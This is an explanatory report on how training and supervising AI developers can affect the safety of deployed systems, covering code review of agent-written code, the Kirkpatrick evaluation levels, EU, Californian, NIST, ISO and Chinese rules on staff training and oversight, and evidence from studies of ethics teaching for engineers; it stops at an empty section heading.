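# Training and supervising AI developers: methods and evidence on safety

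## How training and supervising developers could make an AI system safer

Training and supervising AI developers is meant to make AI systems safer by influencing the people who build them. A company can teach its engineers to recognise harm and prevent faults, or give someone else the power to reject their work. Universities also offer degree courses, professional bodies set codes of conduct, and governments pass laws. These measures share a weakness. They don't directly change the product that causes the harm, so an engineer can pass every test in a course and then ship the same system as before.

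A developer here is anyone whose technical decisions shape an AI system. This includes researchers who train models at frontier laboratories (the few companies that build the most capable models) and downstream developers, who build products on models that another organisation trained. Downstream developers control their product's instructions, filters and access to other software, but usually have little say over the underlying model.

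Ethics training aims to improve how developers notice and reason about harm to others. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 205 academic and 69 practitioner sources on responsible AI and lists ethics training among the things an organisation can do. Its examples all come from universities, such as a three-day MIT course called "Ethics of AI: Safeguarding Humanity". An AI company could provide ethics training by sending its engineers on that course. Issuing only a code of ethics, as Bosch did for its AI work, is a weaker measure because, as Lu and colleagues point out, a code relies on individuals to do the right thing with limited monitoring.

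Skills training teaches techniques, such as secure coding or model evaluation, that prevent or find specific faults. *Educating the Agentic Engineer* (Alenezi, 2026) describes an exercise in which a teacher plants known defects in AI-written work, students review it, and the teacher compares what they found with what was planted. Alenezi designed the exercise for universities, but an AI company could run it with its own staff and code.

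Supervision is any arrangement by which someone other than the developer checks, approves, restricts or stops the developer's work. At the AI company Anthropic, the team behind the coding tool Claude Code uses software to sort each proposed change by risk. According to *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026), a change then needs approval from zero, one or two people, and an unresolved finding from the automated bug or security review blocks it. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders recommended safeguards for powerful models, senior management could accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversaw the decision. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes court testimony from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that it twice formally requested a delay of models.

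### What developers now do

At the leading laboratories, developers no longer write most of the code. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. In January 2026, Nolan (2026) reported in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* that AI was writing all of some engineers' code. Developers now give the work to AI agents, which are programs that take a goal, plan the steps and carry them out. Developers specify what the agent should build, check its work and stop it when it goes wrong.

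Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) quantifies this division of labour using about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to build, what counts as finished) and 20% of the execution decisions. Each instruction led to around ten actions by the agent on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. When the user appeared to be a novice in the subject, 15% of sessions reached success with hard evidence, such as passing tests, compared with 28–33% for users at intermediate level or above. Claude graded both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so part of that gap may be an artefact. Success also meant that users got what they wanted, not that the result was safe. But if the pattern is real, it is encouraging for teachers, because most of the gain came between novice and intermediate level.

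Code review has become the bottleneck in software development. Osmani (2026) observes in *Agentic Code Review* that review used to keep pace without planning because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior could write it. Agents write code too quickly for review to keep pace this way. The best evidence comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), which uses the different times at which 718 firms adopted AI tools to separate the tools' effect from general trends. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, more changes needed revision and reviewers left more comments.

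On 9 November 2026, OpenAI introduced Control Room, which its *Safety* news page describes as a new way to "track and stop AI workloads". Six weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing certain large training runs.

This changes what developers need to learn from training. The agent has largely taken over writing code, so a course in writing secure code is now useful mainly if its graduates can spot insecure code in the agent's work. Alenezi draws here on an old finding that automating the routine part of a job raises the skill that the human supervisor needs, because the human has to step in when the machine fails in an unfamiliar way.

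### From a lesson to a safer system

A lesson changes what reaches users only if six things happen in order. The developer must learn something, notice a hazard in real work, judge it correctly, have the authority and time to act, and change the system, and the change must still be in place at deployment. If any step fails, the lesson does not change the deployed outcome, meaning the faults, incidents and injuries that occur once a system is in use.

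Developers fail to learn when a course is too short or too far removed from their job. Lu and colleagues warn that ethics training may cover only part of what developers need in the time available. Alenezi argues that codes of conduct taught on their own do not carry over into technical decisions. Alenezi's paper synthesizes other people's research and includes no experiment of its own, so it gives a reason to doubt standalone courses but does not measure their effects.

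A developer who has been taught about a hazard must still notice it, which is hard to do quickly. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), when the company launched an automated reviewer in March 2026, customers were telling it that developers were overstretched and skimmed many proposed changes instead of reading them closely. Kerner's *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Anthropic was selling a review tool and another vendor of such tools sponsored the survey, so both had an interest in the problem looking large, though Chen and Stratton's data suggest the same thing. Hazards that arise where two parts of a system meet can be harder to notice, because someone who knows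 only one of the parts may see nothing wrong. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) relays the team's claim that nobody keeps a complete picture of that codebase in their head.

The chain fails at judgement when a developer sees the problem but misreads it. Alenezi cites a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with the AI tools of early 2025 but believed that the tools had made them 20% faster. Those tools are long out of date, so the slowdown is little evidence about today's tools, but the gap between felt and measured performance means that a developer's sense of having checked something well is weak evidence that they did. Alenezi also reports experiments in which people relied less blindly on AI when explanations made checking easy and when the stakes made errors stand out. A company could therefore improve judgement without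 a training course by making its agents show their evidence.

Developers also need the authority and time to act on the risks they see, and some engineers lack one or the other. In Kerner's report, 45% of respondents called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Authority can be limited near the top of a company as well. For example, OpenAI's management could reject its own safety group's recommendations.

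Developers may be unable to fix a problem they find. For example, a downstream developer might find that a medical chatbot recommends dangerous doses. They can add a filter, but the cause is in a model that another company trained, and the filter will catch only the phrasings someone anticipated.

Finally, later work can undo a good change. Wang reports that daily changes to Anthropic's main code repository rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. With that many changes, one engineer's rewrite can remove a safeguard that another added days earlier. The Claude Code team, which works in a separate repository, reruns its automated checks on the latest version of the code just before merging a change. This protects a safeguard only if someone has also written a check that fails when the safeguard is missing.

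### Kirkpatrick's four levels

People who evaluate workplace training have had a vocabulary for this problem since 1959, when Donald Kirkpatrick began to publish a series of four articles in an American trainers' journal. Kirkpatrick wrote of reaction, learning, behaviour and results. The name "levels" came later, according to Kirkpatrick and Kirkpatrick (2009), in *The Kirkpatrick Four Levels*. Reaction is what participants thought of the training, and learning is what they know or can do at the end of it. The Open University's *Training evaluation* glosses behaviour as the impact on the job and results as the impact on the business. Applied to a course for AI developers, the levels line up with the chain like this:

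| Level | What an evaluator could measure | Links of the chain it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction | Scores on a feedback form | None |
| Learning | Quiz scores; planted defects found in an exercise | Learning, plus noticing and judging under test conditions |
| Behaviour | Hazards that developers raise and fix in ordinary work | Noticing, judging, acting and changing the system |
| Results | Faults, incidents and injuries after release | The whole chain, through to deployment |

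Kirkpatrick's model fits imperfectly at the bottom row. It comes from business, where a company could count faster releases as a "result" of its training. For a safety programme, the result has to be the deployed outcome.

Most studies of training for developers measure only reaction and learning, because a researcher can collect both in the classroom on the last day. Measuring behaviour requires access to a company's work weeks or months later. Results are even harder to measure, because outside factors "cloud the true cause of good or poor results", according to ITCILO's *Evaluation level and type*, a handout from the UN labour agency's training centre. At an AI company, the model, the users and the attackers may all change in the months after a course, which makes it hard to separate the course's effect from theirs.

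Most studies therefore use a proxy measure, which is easier to collect and stands in for the deployed outcome. A quiz score is decent evidence about the first link, but it doesn't measure whether anyone at the company can delay a release.

### An example with invented numbers

A small calculation shows how much the later links matter. Every number in it is invented. Suppose that training reaches 90% of a company's engineers and improves the judgement of 50% of those. Half of the engineers who improved can act on what they see, and 60% of hazards lie within an engineer's decision at all. The share of hazards that the programme affects is

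0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.135, or 13.5%.

So a programme with nearly full attendance leads to attempted fixes for about one hazard in seven. Even that estimate is generous, because it ignores fixes that don't work or are lost before release. If four in five worked and were still in place at release, the figure would drop to 10.8%.

Because the factors are multiplied together, a fixed gain raises the total most when it goes to the smallest factor. Here the smallest are judgement and the ability to act. Ten more percentage points on either would lift the total to 16.2%, and further gains on either could in principle lift it to 27%. The same ten points on the share of hazards within an engineer's decision would give 15.75%. Raising attendance from 90% to 100% would give only 15%, and attendance could then rise no further. A company that focuses on its training completion rate is therefore working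 on the factor that can add least to the total.

Judgement and the ability to act come out equal in this example, so the choice depends on which is easier to provide. The ability to act looks easier, because a rule that any engineer may hold a release covers everyone on the day it takes effect, whereas judgement has to be taught to each engineer individually, including every new hire. But under that rule, engineers with poor judgement will hold releases for bad reasons.

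The second 50% in the calculation must describe the engineers whose judgement improved, but a company could easily use the figure for its whole staff instead. If the course works best on juniors and only seniors have the authority to stop anything, the true total could be close to zero. If the engineers who improved are exactly the ones with that authority, the total is 27%.

Teaching acts on the first two factors, reach and judgement, while supervision acts mainly on the other two. A rule that nothing merges without approval gives whoever must approve a change the power to block it, and a board committee can deal with hazards that depend on decisions no engineer makes, such as whether to release a model. Supervision also adds a second chance to catch each hazard. In the example, one engineer has a 22.5% chance (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5) of catching a hazard that lies within their decision. If a second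 engineer with the same chance reads every change independently, at least one of them catches it about 40% of the time, and the share of all hazards affected rises from 13.5% to about 24%. To match that by teaching alone, the company would have to improve the judgement of 89% of the engineers it trains, up from 50%.

Much of that gain depends on the checks being independent. Two engineers who took the same course may miss the same things, and so may two copies of one AI model. This matters because 47% of the respondents in Kerner's report said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote.

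There is some evidence on real supervision, but not much. Between June and September 2026, the number of changes that the Claude Code team merged more than doubled, while the share it later had to undo fell by more than 40%, according to Wang. If the volume exactly doubled and the share fell by exactly 40%, the team would still have undone a fifth more changes than before. There was also no comparison group, and undone changes are only a proxy for harm to users. In a test closer to the deployed outcome, Anthropic ran its automated reviewer over old changes and concluded that the tool would have flagged, before release, about one in three of the bugs that had led to incidents on claude.ai, its public chat service. The test did not show whether the engineers on duty would have believed the warnings and fixed the bugs in time.

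## What laws and standards require of developers' training and oversight

The European Union is the only jurisdiction that legally requires companies across the whole economy to build their staff's understanding of AI, according to Interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), a think-tank brief. The duty is in Article 4 of the EU's AI Act, which a July 2026 amendment weakened. The EU's Code of Practice and the California law SB 53 set stricter rules on supervision for the few companies with the most advanced models. Any company can voluntarily follow the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. China has separate rules on ethics review.

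| Rule | Whom it covers | Status in December 2026 | What a company would show as proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 4 | Companies that provide AI systems in the EU or use them at work | Binding, in a weaker form since 27 July 2026 | An internal record of training or guidance |
| AI Act, Article 17 | Providers of high-risk systems | Binding from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | A documented quality-management system |
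| Code of Practice, Commitment 8 | Signatories with the most advanced models | Voluntary way of meeting binding duties | A safety framework, plus records on request |
| SB 53 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Binding since January 2026 | A published framework, and conduct that matches it |
| NIST framework | Any organisation that adopts it | Voluntary | The organisation's own records |
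| ISO/IEC 42001 | Any organisation that adopts it | Voluntary | Evidence of staff competence, which an auditor can certify |
| China's ethics review measures | Organisations doing ethically sensitive research | In force since December 2023 | An ethics committee and its decisions |

### The EU's AI literacy duty

Article 4 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. In its original form, it required companies to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and anyone else operating AI on their behalf. It covers providers, which put AI systems on the market, and deployers, which use them professionally. AI literacy here means the skills and knowledge to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms.

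The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the law so that companies now only have to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy". They need not guarantee any specific level of literacy in any individual, but they must fit the measures to what their staff already know, the context in which they use the AI and the people it affects. On this wording, a company can comply even if some of its engineers learn nothing from a well-chosen course.

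The legislators explained that a strict duty did not suit every company and burdened small ones most. The Commission's first proposal, in November 2025, went further and would have had governments merely encourage AI literacy. Guides from that period may therefore wrongly state that companies' duty is about to disappear. A&O Shearman's *AI Omnibus approaches the finish line* (2026) interprets the agreed text as a binding obligation of means, so a company must make the effort but need not achieve a particular result.

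Companies need little evidence to show that they meet the AI literacy duty. In the 2025 version of *AI Literacy*, a set of questions and answers, the European Commission said that companies did not have to measure what employees knew or obtain a certificate, and could keep an internal record of training or other guidance. It warned that asking staff to read a system's instructions might not be enough. It also said that people with a degree or experience in AI development would "normally" count as literate without further action, depending on the tool and their qualifications. The duty may therefore require almost nothing new for many of the people who build AI systems. The Commission gave this advice under the duty's original, stricter wording.

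Enforcement, however, has become tougher for some large companies. In 2025 the Commission said that national authorities, not its own AI Office, would enforce Article 4. The Omnibus gives the AI Office sole authority over many systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. The office can fine companies up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching any applicable provision of the Act. Article 4 was not on the Act's original list of provisions that carried fines this large. A frontier laboratory therefore seems to have a lighter duty than before but a larger possible fine for breaching it.

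Companies that want better evidence of training than an attendance list have few ready-made tools. Interface distinguishes completion records, which show that training took place, from assessments, which could show whether understanding improved. It proposes general awareness for everyone, system-specific training for people who use AI in their jobs, and a documented assessment of competence for people who operate or oversee high-risk systems. The proposal has no separate level for the engineers who build the systems. Interface cites a 2024 review which found that the validated tests of AI literacy were designed for students and the general public. It advises against a certificate until better tests exist, because companies might treat it as a formality.

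### High-risk systems

The AI Act goes further for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. Their providers must run a documented quality-management system, and the official text in the European Commission's *Article 17* lists what it must include. Two of the items, resource management and an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff, concern staff. The list has no separate item on training. A company could put training under resource management, but the article does not specify what a developer must know.

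These duties are not yet binding. The Omnibus postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and set 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The legislators blamed late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Most systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Small and medium-sized companies without partner or linked enterprises may meet some of the quality-management requirements in a simplified way, which the Act previously allowed only for the very smallest companies.

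Companies can start preparing with EN 18286, a European standard for AI quality management systems published in July 2026 (BSI, *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management*, 2026). Companies that follow it will be legally presumed compliant only once the EU cites the standard in its Official Journal, according to CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, also has a guide, *Quality management system guideline*, with sections on resources and accountability.

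Outsiders will check only some of these quality-management systems. Under the procedure in the European Commission's *Annex VII*, an assessor examines the quality-management system and then monitors it. But according to the Omnibus's preamble, biometric systems are currently the only stand-alone high-risk AI systems that involve outside assessors. The maker of a hiring tool will assess itself, so outsiders might not read its accountability framework until something goes wrong.

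### The Code of Practice

The Code of Practice covers who supervises whom in much more detail. Its Safety and Security chapter applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning roughly the most capable models on the market. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The experts who led the drafting assumed that the chapter would affect only about 5 to 15 companies. Most downstream developers are therefore not covered by the chapter.

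Signing the Code is voluntary, and companies that don't sign can show compliance with the Act in other ways (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The Omnibus's preamble describes such codes as having "limited legal effect". The duties in the Act itself are binding, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

Commitment 8, in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, deals with the organisation of staff. Measure 8.1 asks companies to define responsibilities for systemic risk at every level. The Code presumes that a company has done so if it makes four assignments appropriate to its risks:

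- A board committee or another independent body oversees how the company manages risk.
- The executives who run research or products own the risks that their work creates, and pass parts of that responsibility down to operational managers.
- At least one executive supports and monitors risk management, and that person must not also run research or products.
- Someone such as the head of internal audit assures the board that the arrangements are adequate, with support from internal auditors and, where appropriate, outside ones.

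Separating the monitoring executive from research and products matters most here, because a head of product who must both launch a model and judge its dangers has a reason to judge them leniently. However, the measure does not give the monitoring executive the power to block a release. Smaller companies can use simpler versions of these arrangements, such as giving the oversight role to one board member instead of a committee.

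Measure 8.2 requires boards and management to oversee the resources given to people with these responsibilities. The resources must include staff, money, information and computing power. Including computing power is sensible because a safety team needs it to run its own tests on a large model. The Code sets no minimum amounts and requires only that the resources be appropriate to the risk.

Measure 8.3 asks companies to promote a "healthy risk culture", meaning habits and incentives that lead staff to take danger seriously. It gives seven examples of indicators:

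1. Leaders set the tone, for instance by clearly communicating the company's safety framework to staff.
2. Staff can discuss and challenge decisions about systemic risk.
3. Risk assessors have the incentives and independence to judge risks without bias, and the company discourages excessive risk-taking.
4. Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know where to raise them and understand the framework.
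5. Staff use internal reporting channels, and the company acts on the reports appropriately.
6. The company reminds workers of its whistleblower policy every year.
7. The company does not retaliate against anyone who, with reasonable grounds, gives the authorities information about systemic risks.

The list ends with "and/or", so a company can promote a healthy culture without meeting every indicator. None of the seven indicators requires a course. The closest is the survey of whether staff understand the framework, since poor results would give a company reason to teach its staff.

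The surveys and reporting channels would produce the most useful data about staff, but the data would be hard to interpret. Engineers may feel comfortable raising concerns because they have never had to raise a serious one. A rise in reports could mean staff trust the channel more, or that the company is creating more hazards. A company would learn more by also tracking how many reports led it to change a model or delay its release.

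### SB 53 and the companies' own frameworks

California's SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest requirements are for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including their internal governance, and then follow it. If they don't, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue.

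OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the company's framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. It mentions staff training once, in a list of security measures against insider threats, where OpenAI promises to screen employees and contractors and give them "regular training". Because the content and frequency of this training aren't specified, OpenAI would probably have to stop training people altogether to break the promise. The framework doesn't commit OpenAI to teaching developers how to recognise a dangerous model.

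The framework is clearer about responsibilities, but mostly about which OpenAI company answers to which regulator. One company is responsible for complying with the California law, and the board of another, OpenAI Ireland Limited, oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. OpenAI's legal team manages changes to the framework, and the company reviews it at least once every 12 months. If a review finds that OpenAI has not followed the EU Code, the company promises to write and carry out a plan to fix the problem. The framework does not identify an executive who monitors risk independently of research and products, as described in Measure 8.1, and it does not discuss risk culture. It refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for more detail on who approves deployments. The framework is only a summary for EU purposes, so the full version may contain more.

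The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave more responsibility to one identifiable person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who approved relevant training and deployment decisions and had to make sure that the policy had enough resources. The policy's security standard required regular information-security training for all employees. The training that both companies promised was about protecting their models from theft or misuse by insiders. Such training is worthwhile, but it would not help an engineer notice that a model gives dangerous medical advice.

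Anthropic wrote that policy before SB 53 took effect. The law has since given companies a reason to promise less, because a company that pledges to test every engineer's competence each year risks a penalty if it misses some. A pledge of "regular training" carries very little risk. Some companies published no framework. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compared eight AI companies with the EU Code and listed frameworks for five: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

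### NIST, ISO and China

The NIST framework, published in 2023, recommends that organisations give staff and partners enough training in AI risk management to carry out their duties. It also recommends processes to define, assess and document the proficiency of the people who operate and work on AI systems. A company that followed both recommendations would have evidence of what its staff could do and which courses they had taken.

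ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, has a more demanding clause on competence. An organisation must work out what competence its people need, make sure they have it through education, training or experience, and keep evidence of it. If it trains them to fill a gap, it must evaluate whether the training worked. No other text covered here explicitly requires this evaluation. The standard leaves the method to the organisation, so one company might use a multiple-choice quiz and another might run Alenezi's planted-defect exercise.

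In China, the general measures on ethics review of science and technology require organisations whose AI research touches ethically sensitive areas to set up an ethics committee. The committee reviews projects before they begin and can refuse them. It also organises ethics training for its members and for researchers, so the measures link training to supervision, which Article 4 does not. Some projects need a second review by outside experts, including work on algorithms that can mobilise public opinion and on highly autonomous decision systems that affect safety or health. The industry ministry published draft AI-specific measures for comment in August 2025, and a final version may now apply to companies working in China.

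### Attendance, documents or effects

Most of these rules cover whether a company has held training, assigned responsibilities and kept records. Attendance is a weaker measure than even reaction, the lowest of Kirkpatrick's four levels of training evaluation. ISO/IEC 42001 covers the second level, learning, and a demanding employer could use it to assess the third, behaviour. Measure 8.3 also partly covers behaviour, since it addresses whether staff raise concerns and whether the company acts on them.

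One argument for regulating through documentation is that an inspector can check a training record in minutes, whereas the outcomes of deployed systems take far longer to measure and are hard to trace back to a course. Accountability documents can also have effects that training records don't show. If a company has to name the executive responsible for a risk, for example, that executive has a personal reason to ask engineers about it.

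The EU Code's rules on reporting outcomes after deployment are separate from its rules on staff. Signatories must report serious incidents to the AI Office, within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and within ten for a death. Their reports must eventually include a root-cause analysis covering the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguards that failed. The Code does not specifically require them to report whether a developer had noticed the hazard beforehand, or had the training to recognise it and the authority to act. A company could include this in its own incident reviews, and over several incidents the findings would show whether its developers needed better training or more authority to stop a release.

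## Teaching ethics to engineers and what it changes

*Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration* (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, 2026) cites a study which found that discussions of ethics almost never arose spontaneously in engineering laboratories. It also cites a study which found that engineering students' concern for public welfare fell during their education. Ethics training is the usual remedy, but developers' workplaces may still stop them from acting on what they learn.

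Organisations teach ethics to engineers in four main forms:

- A code of ethics sets out principles in a document that a developer can read in minutes.
- A separate course, often a semester long, covers ethical theories and past cases of harm.
- Embedded teaching adds short ethics sessions to technical courses, so that students meet an ethical problem alongside the technique that raises it.
- In facilitated sessions, a trainer visits a working team and leads a discussion of the team's own project.

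### Handing out a code

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional computing society, adopted a code of ethics in 1972 and updated it in 2018 for the first time since 1992. The ACM intends the code as a basis for ethical decisions. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether it serves that purpose.

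The participants were 63 students from a third-year software engineering course and 105 professional developers in the US with at least five years' experience. They imagined having just joined a company as its lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The others read that it was based on the ACM code, and saw a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then responded to 11 vignettes, or short written dilemmas. Seven came from questions that programmers had posted online, and four from an older study of corporate codes. In one, the developer could either copy data to a personal hard drive to keep working at home or stay late at the office. Participants picked one of two actions or said they were unsure.

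The code made no statistically significant difference to the answers on any vignette, among students or professionals. The result held when the researchers dropped two students who had barely looked at the code. One vignette resembled the "Dieselgate" scandal, in which Volkswagen's software cut a car's pollution only when it detected an official test. The published counts imply that 21 of the 49 professionals who saw the code would write such software, compared with 21 of the 56 who didn't see it.

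This is fairly good evidence that a code of ethics has no large effect as a reminder, because participants read it just before they decided and no manager was pressing them to ship anything. A developer who signed a code two years ago is much less likely to be influenced by it.

The study could easily have missed a smaller effect, though. On a vignette that split opinion evenly, the difference had to be at least 27 percentage points among professionals, or 35 among students, for a sample of this size to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it. Correcting for 11 separate tests raises those thresholds further. If the code had changed the mind of one developer in ten, McNamara and colleagues would probably have missed it. They also compared the code with a general statement about ethical standards, so the control group was reminded of ethics too.

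Vignettes measure what people intend to do, but a code of ethics might change behaviour without changing intentions. A developer who already thinks a feature is wrong can cite the code when refusing to build it, and an employer can use it to discipline someone. The experiment tested neither of these uses. McNamara and colleagues list six studies from other fields in which people with a code made fewer unethical decisions, and two that found no significant effect.

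In the same experiment, 19 students mentioned Dieselgate when asked whether they recognised any news stories. None of them had agreed to write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. The researchers suggest that teachers could use well-known scandals to influence decisions. That is plausible, but the experiment did not randomly assign students to know about Dieselgate, and those who follow such news may already care more about ethics. The students who knew about the scandal may also have learned only that this particular trick ended badly for Volkswagen.

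### Separate courses

Most evaluations of ethics courses concern scientists in general, not AI developers. *A Meta-Analysis of Ethics Instruction Effectiveness in the Sciences* (Antes et al., 2009) pooled 26 evaluations and found a modest overall effect. A 2017 meta-analysis of 66 studies with 10,069 participants found sizeable benefits and concluded that courses had improved considerably over the previous decade.

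Results from business ethics are less encouraging. Waples, Antes and colleagues (2009), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Business Ethics Instruction*, found that 25 programmes had minimal impact on perceptions, behaviour or awareness. *What is Working, What is Not, and What We Need to Know* (2017) found that focused, workshop-based training for professionals did especially well, but that many measures of success had considerable problems.

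These averages are hard to apply to an AI company. According to *A Taxonomy for Research Integrity Training* (2023), courses differ so much in their goals and evaluation methods that their results are often not comparable. Antes and colleagues found that the measured effect depended partly on which outcome the evaluators chose, so a course can look better because its test was easier. *Modalities for teaching responsible and ethical conduct of research online* (2024) notes that many published studies also leave out essential details of their methods. In *How Do We Know What Works?*, Steele, Mulhearn and colleagues describe the average effect as positive but the variation between programmes as considerable. For a company buying one course, that variation matters more than the average.

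Evidence about conduct is more limited and less favourable. A survey of researchers in Ethiopia, *Magnitude and Factors Associated with Research Misconduct at a Public University* (2025), found no significant link between past ethics training and misconduct. Surveys like this can't establish what training does, since universities may send people to training because their field has a problem. *Testing an active intervention to deter researchers' use of questionable research practices* (2019) reports that an intervention did not have its main expected effect and seemed, if anything, to encourage people to rationalise. It also cites research in which trainees became overconfident in their ability to handle ethical problems. A bad course could therefore make conduct worse, since an overconfident engineer might be less likely to ask for a second opinion.

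### REGAIN

REGAIN is a set of survey measures for finding out which parts of a student's thinking an ethics course changes. Foster-Hanson, Oktar and colleagues developed it at Princeton University and Swarthmore College with funding from Google, and they describe it in *Psychological Measurement of Technology Ethics Education using the REGAIN Empirical Framework* (2025). They argue that most existing tests measure how well students judge a moral problem that someone has already pointed out, whereas developers must first notice the problem themselves.

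The researchers tried REGAIN on an undergraduate technology ethics course that enrolled 132 students in spring 2023. The course combined ethical theories, cases of harm and role-plays of software development. After it ended, 67 of its students and a control group of 315 others from the same university each read four scenarios about developing a product, such as facial recognition software. The first two scenarios did not mention ethical concerns, and the last two stated them explicitly. The researchers asked about ethics only after students had described how they would make decisions in the first two, because asking earlier would have alerted them to the ethical concerns.

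The six parts of REGAIN, whose initials spell the name, gave these results. The numbers are average scores, with the course students first.

| Part | What students rated | How course students differed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Their reliance on deliberation and intuition | More deliberation (5.82 against 5.43), less intuition (3.54 against 4.05) |
| Evaluation | How hard and predictable the decision was, and their confidence | Found consequences less predictable (3.49 against 4.10); no significant difference in confidence |
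| Goals | The weight they would give to the company, their career, users and society | Less weight on the company (4.74 against 5.13), more on society (5.72 against 5.36) |
| Awareness | Whether the situation raised moral issues | More aware overall (5.77 against 5.20) |
| Information | Whether they would seek more information, and from whom | More likely to seek it (6.13 against 5.72) and to consult people with different perspectives (5.92 against 5.51) |
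| Norms | What developers normally prioritise | Thought developers put more weight on their own careers |

Most differences are about half a point, and the scales for awareness and goals ran from 1 to 7. Course students were no surer of their own decisions, which is reassuring given the worry about overconfidence. They also thought the consequences were harder to predict.

Foster-Hanson and colleagues found that students who took the course were not significantly better at recognising moral issues when the scenario left them unstated. They suggest that the sample may have been too small, or that one course may not be enough for students with little work experience. This disappointing result is the one a company would care about most, because specifications at work don't usually spell out their ethical concerns.

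The study cannot show that the course caused any of the differences. The researchers planned to compare answers from before and after the course, but they dropped that comparison because only 33 course students completed both surveys. That left one comparison, made after the course, between people who had chosen an ethics course and people who mostly hadn't. Students who already deliberate carefully may be more likely to sign up. About half of the class then volunteered for the study, and they may have been the half that liked the course. Answers from before the course suggest that the two groups began with similar traits, but 33 students are too few to be sure. The course may also have taught students which answers an ethics researcher wants.

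### Ethics inside technical courses

The founders of Harvard's Embedded EthiCS programme noticed in their own classes that even students who cared about ethics forgot about it once they were absorbed in a technical design task. They therefore added ethics to ordinary computer science courses, hoping that repetition would make it a habit (Grosz et al., 2019, *Embedded EthiCS*).

A doctoral student or postdoctoral researcher in philosophy works with the course's professor to find an ethical problem in the technical material. The philosopher then leads one or two classes on it and sets an assignment. In the machine learning course, students discussed an employer whose hiring procedure had a sound business reason but produced results that correlated with applicants' race. They compared theories of what makes discrimination wrong, then had to design a fairer hiring algorithm and defend their choices.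 Students in a programming languages course, who had been learning to verify that a program meets its technical specification, considered how to write an ethical specification as well.

Bringing in philosophers may keep technical AI classes from covering ethics too narrowly, a common weakness. A review of US courses, cited in *Models of Agency in AI Ethics Education* (Peris and Scantamburlo, 2025), found that these classes tended to cover only topics such as bias, fairness or privacy, usually as mathematics and near the end of the course. Separate ethics courses more often dealt with wider social consequences.

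Harvard ran ethics sessions in 14 courses over three semesters and surveyed the students. In every course, more than 80% agreed that the sessions were interesting, though in Kirkpatrick's terms this measures only their reaction. The sessions worked best when the professor attended and the assignment counted towards the grade, because students then saw ethics as part of the course. The professor's involvement took only about three hours.

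The University of Toronto has collected better evidence on embedding, and the Embedded Ethics Education Initiative's *Publications and Presentations* summarises three studies. In 2022, students reported more interest in ethics, and more confidence in identifying and raising ethical issues, after two sessions in one course. The 2023 study found that more sessions were not necessarily better and that a modest number, spread over a degree, might be enough to sustain these attitudes. The 2024 study followed students into work placements, and its results suggested that the sessions had helped them recognise and handle ethical issues there. This is closer to real work than anything Harvard measured, but it still relies on students' own accounts. *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education*, a study at Northeastern University, also reports positive results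 but acknowledges that the popularity of embedding has outpaced the evidence for it.

*Training Ethically Responsible AI Researchers* (Yuan, Vanea and colleagues, 2020) describes an Oxford doctoral programme in health data science that makes students apply ethics to their own research. In their first year, students assess the ethical impact of two group and two individual projects. In the second year, they do the same for their planned doctoral research and present it to their supervisors and classmates. A student who finds a serious problem at that stage can still change the design. However, the only evidence that the training works is the reflections of two students, who are also the paper's lead authors.

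### A randomised trial in university laboratories

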